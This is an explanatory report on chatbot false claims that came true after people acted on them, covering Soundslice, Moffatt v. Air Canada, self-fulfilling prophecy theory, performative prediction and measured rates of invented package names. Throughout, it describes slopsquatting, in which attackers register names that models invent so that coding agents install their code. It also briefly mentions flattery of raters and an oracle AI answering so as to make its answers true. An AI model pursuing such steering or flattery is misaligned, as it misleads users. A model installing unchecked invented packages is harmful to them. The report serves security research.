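# Chatbot hallucinations that came true after people acted on them

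## What it means for a chatbot's false claim to come true

People sometimes act on false statements made by AI chatbots. In a few known cases, their actions made the statements wholly or partly true.

The most repeatable examples come from software. Models that write code recommend packages (ready-made pieces of software) that do not exist, and people have since registered some of the invented names, so downloads that used to fail now succeed. Adrian Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, described how users kept arriving at his sheet-music company, Soundslice, because ChatGPT's answers wrongly stated that it could import a plain-text guitar notation. Soundslice then built the feature. The best-known legal case began in November 2022, when a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, a refund rule that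 contradicted the airline's policy. Moffatt relied on this rule when buying tickets, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay damages.

The phrase "came true" needs a definition because acting on a chatbot's false claim doesn't always make the claim true. Someone can register a name the chatbot invented without creating the thing it refers to, and an airline can pay one passenger without adopting the refund policy its chatbot described. The definition requires some technical background.

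### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue new text. ChatGPT is a language model that people use through a chat window. A language model answers a question one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. It doesn't look anything up unless its developers have connected it to a search tool or a database. It produces true and false sentences in the same way, and they read alike. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

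In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They explain that a model trained on enough text rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get them right only if they appeared often enough in its training text.

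They turn this into a mathematical lower bound. Suppose someone mixes true statements half and half with random plausible errors, and then uses the model's own probabilities to sort the mixture. A statement goes on the "valid" pile if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of plausible errors. For a model fresh from the first stage of training, the following then holds:

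error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that a statement the model generates is wrong. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after this stage. For birthdays the term in brackets is tiny too, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. So a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Package names probably fall somewhere between spelling and birthdays. Naming habits make many combinations of words plausible, but which of them programmers have published is close to arbitrary.

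Later training could in principle teach a model to output "I don't know" in such cases, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The other is that human raters, whose judgments steer the later training, prefer answers that agree with them.

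The wording of an answer also gives little warning that it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was a weak way to tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who acts on a confident falsehood is therefore not being especially careless.

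### Packages, registries and install commands

A *package* is reusable code that programmers install by name instead of writing it themselves. It comes from a *registry*, a public store such as PyPI for the programming language Python or npm for JavaScript. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes PyPI as open to all Python developers and states that every project on it must have a unique name.

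A programmer installs a package by typing `pip install` or `npm install` followed by its name. The installer sends the name to the registry, then downloads and installs whatever package is registered under it. A related command, `npx`, fetches a package and runs it in one step. If nobody has registered the name, the command stops with a "not found" error. *npx Confusion* describes how Charlie Eriksen got that error in July 2025 while following a database tool's documentation. He points out that if somebody had registered the missing name, he would have seen a short request for confirmation instead and would have typed "y". Nothing in that request shows whether the package is malware or a legitimate tool.

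Anyone with an email address can register a package name. Uploads are free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first one (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Churilov also found that five models from 2026 invented 3.6–5.0% of the package names they mentioned. Chatbots therefore keep making false claims about packages, and a stranger can make part of such a claim true for free. Very few other false claims are this easy to make true; Soundslice, for example, had to write software.

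Who runs the install command also matters. A coding assistant suggests code and commands, and a programmer decides whether to run them, which gives the programmer a chance to question whether a package exists. A *coding agent* can remove that chance because it runs commands itself, including the ones that install packages. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen found an invented package name in "skill files", plain-text instructions that people write or generate for agents and then copy between projects. By his account, an agent that loads such a file runs the command as written and confirms the installation when prompted.

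### Slopsquatting

*Slopsquatting* is registering a package name that language models tend to invent, so that people or agents who follow a model's suggestion install the registrant's code. The word dates from April 2025. Andrew Nesbitt, who created the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, recalls discussing package registries' logs of failed lookups that month with Seth Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. These logs show which nonexistent packages people have tried to install, and therefore which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker. Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name, Larson came up with "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. Sarah Gooding (2025) had published an article about it for the security company Socket by 8 April.

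The word "slopsquatting" combines "slop," a common term of abuse for AI output, with "typosquatting," the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names and waiting for someone to mistype. The attack is older than its name. Bar Lanyado called it "AI Package Hallucination" in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* in March 2024, and had begun testing models for it about six months earlier.

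People use the word "slopsquatting" differently. Nesbitt's post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, confined it to a bad actor who registers the invented name maliciously. Eriksen applies it to a name that he claimed himself to keep attackers from getting it first. He uploaded a *placeholder package*, an empty, harmless package that someone registers to reserve a name or to count how often people install it. The difference in intent matters a great deal for security, but less for whether a false claim came true, because an attacker and a researcher can both register the name.

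### Three tests for "came true"

A hallucination has come true if the claim was false when the model generated it, a fact matching the claim exists later, and the output helped cause that fact.

Whether a package name counts as invented depends on the date used to judge it. The obvious test is an *existence check*, which looks the name up in the registry, but it will pass an invented name as genuine if someone registered it after the model produced it. Churilov therefore compares when the model produced each name with when the package appeared. An out-of-date reference list causes the opposite mistake. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper relied on lists from 2025, and 161 names that had looked invented turned out to belong to packages that existed before the models named them. Another 54 apparent inventions came from correct code, since a Python package can have one name in the registry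 and a different one inside a program. Without this checking, all of these names would have counted as false claims, and the 161 could have been mistaken for false claims that later came true.

A false statement about the present was still false when it was made, even if the same words later become true. In the months before July 2025, ChatGPT wrongly told people that Soundslice could import guitar notation, and users who followed the advice found a scanner that could not read the file. The same answer is correct if ChatGPT gave it after the company released its importer. If ChatGPT had instead predicted in May 2025 that Soundslice *would* import guitar notation by the end of the year, the statement would have been true all along, and the case would not belong in this report. Most of the claims covered here are in the present tense, such as that a package exists, a site has a certain feature,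 or an airline refunds fares on certain terms.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, and the best evidence usually comes from the person who acted. Holovaty says Soundslice built the importer because ChatGPT was sending it users. Lanyado and Eriksen say they registered names because models had produced them. Eriksen also traced his name, `react-codeshift`, to a single batch of 47 model-generated skill files from October 2025, which makes a human origin unlikely. When a stranger registers a name without explanation, the record includes a date and an owner but no motive, and Churilov declines to infer one.

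Such a registration may have happened without the model's influence. `react-codeshift` reads like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, and a programmer with a new tool for the same job could easily have chosen it. In a case of *common cause* like this, a model and a person arrive at the same name separately because both follow the same naming habits. Invented names can also come from sources other than models. The missing package that Eriksen found in July 2025 was named in a project's own documentation.

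With packages, people easily confuse the cause of the registration with the cause of the downloads. Lanyado's package exists because of what models generated, but the people who then downloaded it may or may not have been following a model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a summary of his experiment, calls the cause of the downloads unclear. Larson told The Register, in *LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025), that counting the attempted installs that hallucinations cause is difficult and probably impossible without more transparency. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a model caused anything, though the package's existence may be solid evidence.

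### How closely the later fact matches

A false claim can come true more or less completely. In the most complete cases, what the model described now exists and works. For example, Soundslice users can now import guitar notation from a ChatGPT answer, as the answer described.

Often a package with the invented name comes to exist, but its contents differ from what the chatbot described. An instruction to install a package implies at least two claims, that a package of this name exists and that it does a certain job. The skill files that Eriksen found presented `react-codeshift` as a tool for updating older code written with React, a popular JavaScript library. When he claimed the name on 14 January 2026, the first claim became true, but the second stayed false because his package was empty. For his test, Lanyado likewise uploaded an empty package, called `huggingface-cli`. The real tool of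 that name comes with a different package. A news report in the AI Incident Database described his upload as having "turned that made-up dependency into a real one", although only the name had become real.

When someone registers a package name that a chatbot invented, the user can be worse off than if the package still didn't exist. Before the name is registered, the install command fails, which alerts the user to the false claim. Afterwards the command succeeds, but it doesn't install the software the chatbot described. If an attacker registered the name, it installs malware instead.

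In the weakest degree, the claim stays false but the person who relied on it is compensated. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt to apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, while the airline's own web page excluded applications after travel. (The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model.) The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. This left Moffatt in roughly the same financial position as if the chatbot had been right. Air Canada did not adopt the chatbot's rule, and a representative had written that the company would update the chatbot, which means changing its answer to fit the existing policy.

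Strictly, then, the case does not meet the requirement that a fact match the claim. The award even depends on the claim being false. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and if the airline had offered refunds on the chatbot's terms, there would have been nothing to compensate.

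## Theories of statements that change what they describe

Long before chatbots, sociologists and philosophers studied statements that change the facts they describe, and in 2020 machine-learning researchers formalized one version of the idea mathematically. The three fields' accounts are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary, but they differ in what changes the facts: people's beliefs, a social convention, or the deployment of a predictive model.

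### Merton: a false belief that makes itself true

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes an imaginary bank that fails because of a false rumour. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, and it could turn much of what it owns into cash. One Wednesday, some two dozen factory workers queue to withdraw their savings because they have heard that the bank is insolvent. The growing queue convinces other depositors to do the same, and within two days the bank is insolvent.

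Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false "definition of the situation", or account of how things stand, that leads people to behave in a new way that makes it true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. He also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Despite the word "prophecy", the rumour was a claim about the present, that the bank *was* insolvent, just as a chatbot's false claim may be that a package exists.

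Merton warned that the origin of such a belief becomes hard to see, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof of having been right all along. Similarly, someone who now hears from ChatGPT that Soundslice imports guitar notation, and tries it, finds a working importer and no sign that the answer was once wrong.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, described a process in which person X believes that Y has some property and acts on that belief, and the action gives Y the property. The belief is self-fulfilling only if Y would have turned out differently had X believed something else. Biggs used this test to question one of Merton's examples, in which white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they thought Black Americans were less intelligent. If that belief was only an excuse for hostility, changing it would not have changed how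 white Americans acted. The same doubt can arise about a company that cites ChatGPT as its reason for adding a feature, since it might have built the feature anyway.

Biggs added a second condition, that at least one person involved must misunderstand the process and think the belief was accurate from the start. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they all know that is why, so he did not count their expectation as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

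The chatbot cases fit this stricter definition badly, because the people who believe the false claim are not the people who make it true. In Merton's story, the depositors who believe the rumour also ruin the bank. At Soundslice, users believed ChatGPT's claim, but the people who made it true knew it was false. A slopsquatter also has to know that the package doesn't exist yet, and gains only if other people believe it does. The broader definition covers both Merton's bank and the chatbot cases, since it requires only that a claim, false when made, leads people to act so that it becomes true.

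### Austin: saying the words performs the act

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin examined sentences that look like statements but perform an action instead of describing one. A person who smashes a bottle against a ship and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" names the ship by saying the words, if the setting is right. Austin called such utterances *performative*, and held that they are neither true nor false, although they can fail.

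Austin listed what performative utterances need to succeed. A community must accept a procedure in which certain words have a certain effect, and the right people must carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. If any of this is missing, the act "misfires" and does not take place. Austin imagined smashing the bottle against a new ship and naming it the *Mr. Stalin* when somebody else had the job of naming it, in which case the ship doesn't get that name. Some procedures also call for sincere intentions and suitable conduct afterwards, but a breach of these is only an "abuse", and the act still takes place, as when someone makes a promise without meaning to keep it.

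ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice could not have worked in this way, because no convention lets an outsider give a product a feature by announcing that it has one. Uploading a package comes much closer, because registries have an accepted procedure for giving an unused name to whoever uploads a package under it. Austin allowed for such acts without speech, such as placing a bet by putting a coin in a machine. In slopsquatting, the person who uploads the package performs the act that makes it exist, and the model only supplies the name. A company's own chatbot is a harder case, because the law may hold the company to what the chatbot says.

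Austin also distinguished what people do *in* saying something, such as warning or promising, from what they bring about *by* saying it, such as alarming or persuading someone. He called the first *illocutionary* and the second *perlocutionary*. Illocutionary acts depend on convention, but almost any utterance can have perlocutionary effects in the right circumstances, so he ruled out those effects as grounds for calling an utterance performative. In a footnote he added that a statement can have any number of effects on people and still be true or false. A false claim that a package exists is therefore an ordinary false statement, even if it prompts someone to create the package.

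Later writers used "performative" more loosely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the machine learning term "performativity" back to Austin, but in machine learning the term covers any influence a prediction has on what it predicts, which is the kind of effect Austin excluded. A *performative output*, one that helps to cause or prevent the state of affairs it describes, is performative in this looser, causal sense.

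*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises three grades of performativity that the sociologist of finance Donald MacKenzie distinguished in 2006. In the weakest, people use an economic model. In a stronger one, using the model changes what they do. In the strongest, which he called "Barnesian", using the model makes the world more like it. The standard example of Barnesian performativity is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which shaped how traders behaved until the market resembled it. Biggs treats "Barnesian performativity" as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy.

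### Performative prediction: a model changes the data that test it

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that any authoritative forecast of the economy would change what people did and so become invalid. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast ŷ and the outcome R(ŷ) that follows its publication are both numbers between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if ŷ = R(ŷ). If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one correct forecast must exist. This is because the graph of R crosses a square from left to right without a break, so it must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

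Machine learning researchers mostly assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives two medical examples, which show that a prediction can cause the predicted outcome or prevent it. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient out.

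The formal theory uses θ for the settings (parameters) of a model. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that arises after someone deploys the model with those settings. A single piece of data is z, and loss(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on it. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of loss(z; θ)

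In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D, and the model's parameters θ appear only in the loss. Here the distribution also depends on θ, because changing the model changes the data it is tested on.

A model can therefore be best in two senses. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D.

- A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ*)). It is the best model for the data that it produced, so retraining on those data gives no reason to change it.
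- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)). Here each model faces the data that it would itself produce.

An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, neither property implies the other. Stability is much easier to check, because a developer can deploy one model, collect data and see whether any other model fits the data better. Establishing optimality would require knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data collected after its deployment give no reason to replace it.

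Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data shift little enough in response to the model. Let ε be the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters, θ, let β be a bound on how much the slope of the loss changes per unit shift in the data, and let γ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

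Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split the performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is how poorly the new model fits the world as it is, and they call reducing it *learning*. The part in square brackets is how much the new model's error rises or falls because the model changes the world, and they call reducing that *steering*. A model can therefore score well by describing the facts accurately or by changing them to be closer to its descriptions.

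### An invented example: the missing feature

All the numbers in this example are invented. Users ask an assistant in 1,000 chats a day whether a product has a feature that it lacks. The assistant answers yes in a share q of the chats and no in the rest. Of the users who get a yes, 2% try to use the feature, so the company sees 1,000 × q × 0.02 = 20q attempts a day. It builds the feature if attempts reach 5 a day, which happens if q is 0.25 or more.

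| Share of chats answered yes (q) | Attempts a day | Does the company build it? | Wrong answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0% |
| 0.20 | 4 | No | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 | Yes | 75% |
| 0.60 | 12 | Yes | 40% |
| 1 | 20 | Yes | 0% |

The last column is the performative risk, with each wrong answer counting as a loss of 1. "Never assert" (q = 0) and "always assert" (q = 1) both bring it to zero, so both are optimal, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Both are also stable, since each is the best policy for the world it produces. If the developer retrains the assistant to match the facts, the result depends on its starting q. An assistant that starts at 0.20 ends up at 0, and one that starts at 0.30 ends up at 1.

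Splitting the risk shows that "always assert" gets its perfect score entirely from steering, since it is wrong every time while the feature is missing. "Never assert" is already right every time during that period and needs no steering. If the company took 30 days to build the feature, users would meanwhile receive 30,000 false answers and make 600 failed attempts, none of which count in the final accuracy score.

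Researchers have found the same difficulty in more general settings. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) calls accuracy a potentially "paradoxical notion" when predictions shape outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration, roughly that its probabilities match what then happens across many groups of cases, and still have the highest possible performative risk. The choice between the two policies has to rest on other grounds, such as whether the feature is worth its cost and whether misleading users in the meantime is acceptable. An oracle AI, a proposed system that only answers questions, might also have an incentive to give answers that make themselves true.

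"Always assert" can be stable without being optimal. Suppose the company in the example instead builds an importer that works on only 90% of users' files, and the assistant cannot tell which files will fail. "Always assert" is now wrong 10% of the time. It is still stable, because yes is the better answer once the importer exists. But it is no longer optimal, because "never assert" would have kept the company from building the importer and been right every time. Retraining would not reveal this, since the data come only from the world in which the company built the importer.

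A model can also be optimal without being stable. A navigation app might tell a share q of drivers that a side road is clear and tell the rest that it is jammed. If the road jams whenever q is at least 0.25, the app is most accurate at exactly 0.25, where a quarter of drivers get a wrong answer. But the road is then jammed, so retraining on the new data makes the app tell everyone that it is jammed. The road clears, the next retraining makes the app tell everyone that it is clear, and the cycle repeats. The 1954 argument does not apply here, because the road goes from clear to jammed in a single jump.

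Audience size also matters, because a widely used assistant can make a false claim come true when a less used one making the same claim could not. In the first example, an assistant with fewer than 250 relevant chats a day could never produce 5 attempts, even if it always answered yes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related measure, *performative power*, for how far a firm can influence people's behaviour.

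### Why a model's answer and a later fact might match

We know the cause in the invented example, but in a real case someone finds a made-up name in a model's output and a package with that name in the registry, and has to work out how the two are connected. A person may have registered the name after seeing a model recommend it. The output and the package could also have a common cause, such as shared naming habits.

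The model may also have learned the name from a package that once existed. An author can withdraw a package while tutorials that mention it stay online and enter a model's training text. The model's output is then outdated, but it looks invented to anyone who checks only the current registry. If somebody later reuses the name, a hallucination seems to have come true, when in fact an old name has been revived. This explains where the model got the name, but not why somebody reused it. The new owner may have followed the model's output or an old link.

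| Explanation | If the model had never produced the name | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The output caused the fact | The package or feature would not have appeared | A statement from the person who acted; failed installs or support requests that begin when the model starts giving the answer |
| Common cause | It would probably have appeared anyway | People choosing the name before the model was available; equally natural names, absent from model output, attracting registrants just as often |
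| The name is an old one | It depends on why someone revived it | Registry history, archived pages or old code containing the name from before the model's training |

Dates alone rarely show which of the three explanations is correct. A model's output cannot have caused a registration that came before it, but a registration that came afterwards is consistent with all three.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, showed why it is hard to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features it is based on. They wanted to know the average outcome Y for a person with features x if someone set the prediction to ŷ, written E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to observing which prediction the model made. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same features, the records contain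 no outcomes for people with those features who received a different prediction, and more data of the same kind would not help.

They identified conditions under which the effect can still be measured. The simplest is randomness in the predictions, which chatbots usually have because they often give different answers to the same question. A researcher could take names that an assistant was equally likely to produce and compare how often people later registered the ones it happened to give users and the ones it didn't. A higher rate for the names users saw would be good evidence that the output influenced registrations. Another condition is that predictions fall into a few separate categories while people's features vary smoothly, as when a lender treats two nearly identical applicants differently. This is hard to apply to package names, which don't vary along a smooth scale. All their methods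 need a record of what the model predicted. For chatbots, that means logs of what users were shown, which outside researchers seldom have.

Biggs recommends studying self-fulfilling prophecies through natural experiments in which the original belief was certainly false, such as a Ponzi scheme, whose investments cannot earn the promised returns. A package name so odd that a programmer would be unlikely to choose it serves a similar purpose, because it makes a common cause improbable. A model update could provide another test. If a new version stops producing a name and failed installs of that name then drop sharply, the old version was probably sending people to it, though the drop is not evidence of why anyone registered the name.

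### A claim about the present is not a forecast

Performative risk suits forecasts because it scores a model on what happens after deployment. But a hallucinated feature is a claim about the present. The measure would eventually give a perfect score to a chatbot that always says the feature exists, ignoring the false answers that led the company to build it. A fair score for such claims would compare each answer with the facts on the day the user received it. Merton's bank example handles this better, since he still counted the rumour as false after the bank had failed.

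Other parts of the theory apply well to chatbots. A chatbot's answers can change the facts that later answers describe, more than one self-consistent result is possible, and accuracy may not show which is better. The distinction between learning and steering also applies, as does Fybish and Susnjak's distinction between changes that a model causes and changes that would have happened without it. The second distinction is another form of the common-cause problem.

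The guarantee about retraining does not apply to the chatbot cases. It requires that small changes in a model produce only small changes in the data, but one person can make a false claim true at once by registering a package. The theory also assumes that a developer measures the results and retrains the model on them, but Soundslice could build its importer without anyone checking ChatGPT's answers against Soundslice's list of features. Performative prediction usually concerns many separate predictions, such as one for each loan applicant, whereas thousands of chatbot users may receive the same claim about a single product. This makes the chatbot cases more like the public economic forecasts of 1954.

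The basic theory also leaves out history, because in it deploying a given model always produces the same data, whichever models came before. History does matter for packages and features. If the assistant in the invented example answered yes until the company built the feature and then switched to "never assert", the feature would still be there, and all the assistant's answers would now be wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions of the theory in which earlier deployments also affect the data, and these suit software better. Merton thought people could stop a self-fulfilling prophecy by giving up the false belief that started it. With packages, that works only until somebody registers the name, because the package then stays in the registry even if every model stops recommending it.

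## Laboratory measurements of how often models invent names

A slopsquatter has to predict which package names models will invent and register them before users try to install them. Press coverage focuses more on how often models invent names than on how predictable those names are.

### The 2024 baseline

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half the tasks were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from the official descriptions of widely downloaded packages.

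Code often doesn't show which packages it needs, and only 7% of the responses contained an install command. The researchers therefore also asked each model, for every sample, which packages its code required and which packages would help with the original task. They reasoned that a programmer whose code failed to run would ask similar questions. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

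The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that didn't exist, under 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. The often-quoted figure of one invented package in five therefore mainly describes the open models, many of them small. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% for Python and 4.00% for JavaScript. The open model CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26% and 36%.

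All 16 models invented more names when the task was about something that had become popular within the previous year, which their training text was less likely to cover.

### What the invented names look like

Spracklen and colleagues measured how far each invented Python name was from the nearest real one by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Only 13.4% of the names were one or two edits away, as few as a typing mistake might produce. Another 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more.

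Press accounts describe these groups differently. The software security company Aikido Security calls 38% of the names "conflations" of two real ones, such as `express-mongoose`. Root.cz's Czech article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* credits Aikido with a breakdown of 38% conflations, 13% near-misspellings and 51% pure inventions, and a Taiwanese article, *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), gives the same numbers. The percentages add up to 102%, and Spracklen and colleagues never counted conflations. They wrote only that a distance of three to five edits would suggest a shared root word or concept. Edit distance is also a poor way to find blends. `express-mongoose` is eight edits from `mongoose` and nine from `express`, so such a blend can easily end up in the most distant group.

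The paper identifies two possible origins for the invented Python names. Of these names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages, which are in a different registry. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and had since disappeared. At least for these models and this period, names that seem invented are therefore rarely those of former packages.

### How researchers decide that a name is invented

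In April 2026 Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models, and in November 2026 he rechecked every name with a stricter procedure:

1. Software extracts names from `pip install` and `npm install` commands, and from import statements, the lines in which a program loads the code it needs.
2. It discards text that cannot be an installable package, such as file paths, names that the registry's rules forbid, and modules that come with the programming language.
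3. It discards a name that appears only in import statements if a published table links that name to an existing package.
4. It looks up each remaining name in the live registry by two independent methods, and repeats both at least 12 hours later. A name counts as absent only if all four lookups agree.
5. If the package exists but someone created it after the date of the response, the name still counts as invented.

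Names with conflicting or unclear results go into a separate "unknown" category. The procedure reduced 3,445 candidates to 2,282 distinct invented names.

The third step keeps correct code from counting as a hallucination when a module and its package have different names, as with PyYAML, which a program loads with `import yaml`. Spracklen and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the models for package names instead of reading the imports. But a user who sees an import fail may mistakenly type `pip install` followed by the module name. Churilov therefore keeps a name as a candidate if it appears in an install command in any response.

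Counting built-in modules as invented packages can distort the rate even more. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate of 24.7% across its models, but counting standard library modules would have raised it to 32.3%. Churilov found no built-in modules miscounted this way among his own earlier candidates.

Other errors make the rate look too low. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because their lists may already have included invented names that people had registered. Churilov's software misses install commands for tools other than `pip` and `npm`, which may also lower the count.

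### Five models from 2026

Churilov's corrected results cover 199,840 responses, about 40,000 from each model. A "mention" is one package name extracted from a response.

| Model | Invented share of Python mentions | Invented share of JavaScript mentions | Invented share of all mentions | Responses with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
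| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per response, largely because of refusals, in which a model declines or returns no usable code. A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers the rate per response but not the rate per mention. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's responses contained an invented name, a higher rate than for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2. This figure may still be misleading, because the prompts the model answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused.

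Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and notes that Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.63% nearly equals GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python. All five newer models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on Python, and all five did better than its 4.00% on JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues also obtained names mostly by asking follow-up questions, while Churilov read the code. Differences of about a percentage point between the 2024 and 2026 results therefore can't show whether models have improved.

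The difference between open and commercial models has changed far more. In 2024, open models invented names at four times the commercial rate, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, falls within the commercial range. It is also much larger than any open model Spracklen and colleagues tested, and Churilov acknowledges that smaller open models may still invent names at the old rate.

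The two studies differ on whether models invent package names more often for Python or JavaScript. In the 2024 study, the average rate was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript, but every model in the 2026 study had a higher rate for Python. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming style better than Python's more varied one, but he did not test this explanation.

### Why Churilov withdrew the earlier figures

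Until November 2026, versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62–6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models had invented. The corrected figures are 3.63–5.02% and 104 names. The earlier figures were too high mainly because of module names and outdated lists.

Churilov corrected Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 he removed, 189 were module names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed when the model named them, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were unclear, and one was a variant spelling.

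The count of 127 names was also wrong. The stored data gave 139, and Churilov could not reproduce the earlier total. He removed 26 names that came only from correct import statements, five that belonged to existing packages, three whose status was unclear and one that the software had extracted wrongly.

The old numbers still circulate. 張's October 2026 article gives both of them, as does Mittelstand Cafe's *Paket-Halluzination*, a German press text based on the August version of Churilov's paper. Both texts accurately reported what Churilov had published at the time, and Mittelstand Cafe warned readers that the lists were old and that he planned a recheck. They also report that attackers could still register 53 of the shared names. Churilov has dropped that figure too, because PyPI's security team told him how many names on the old list were available but not which ones.

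### Predictability matters more than the average rate

The average rate can be a poor guide. Suppose two hypothetical assistants, A and B, each mention nonexistent packages 5,000 times a month. A never repeats a name, while B produces the same 50 names 100 times each month. Their rates are identical, but someone who registered all of A's names from January would catch nobody in February, while someone who registered B's 50 names would catch everyone who tried to install one.

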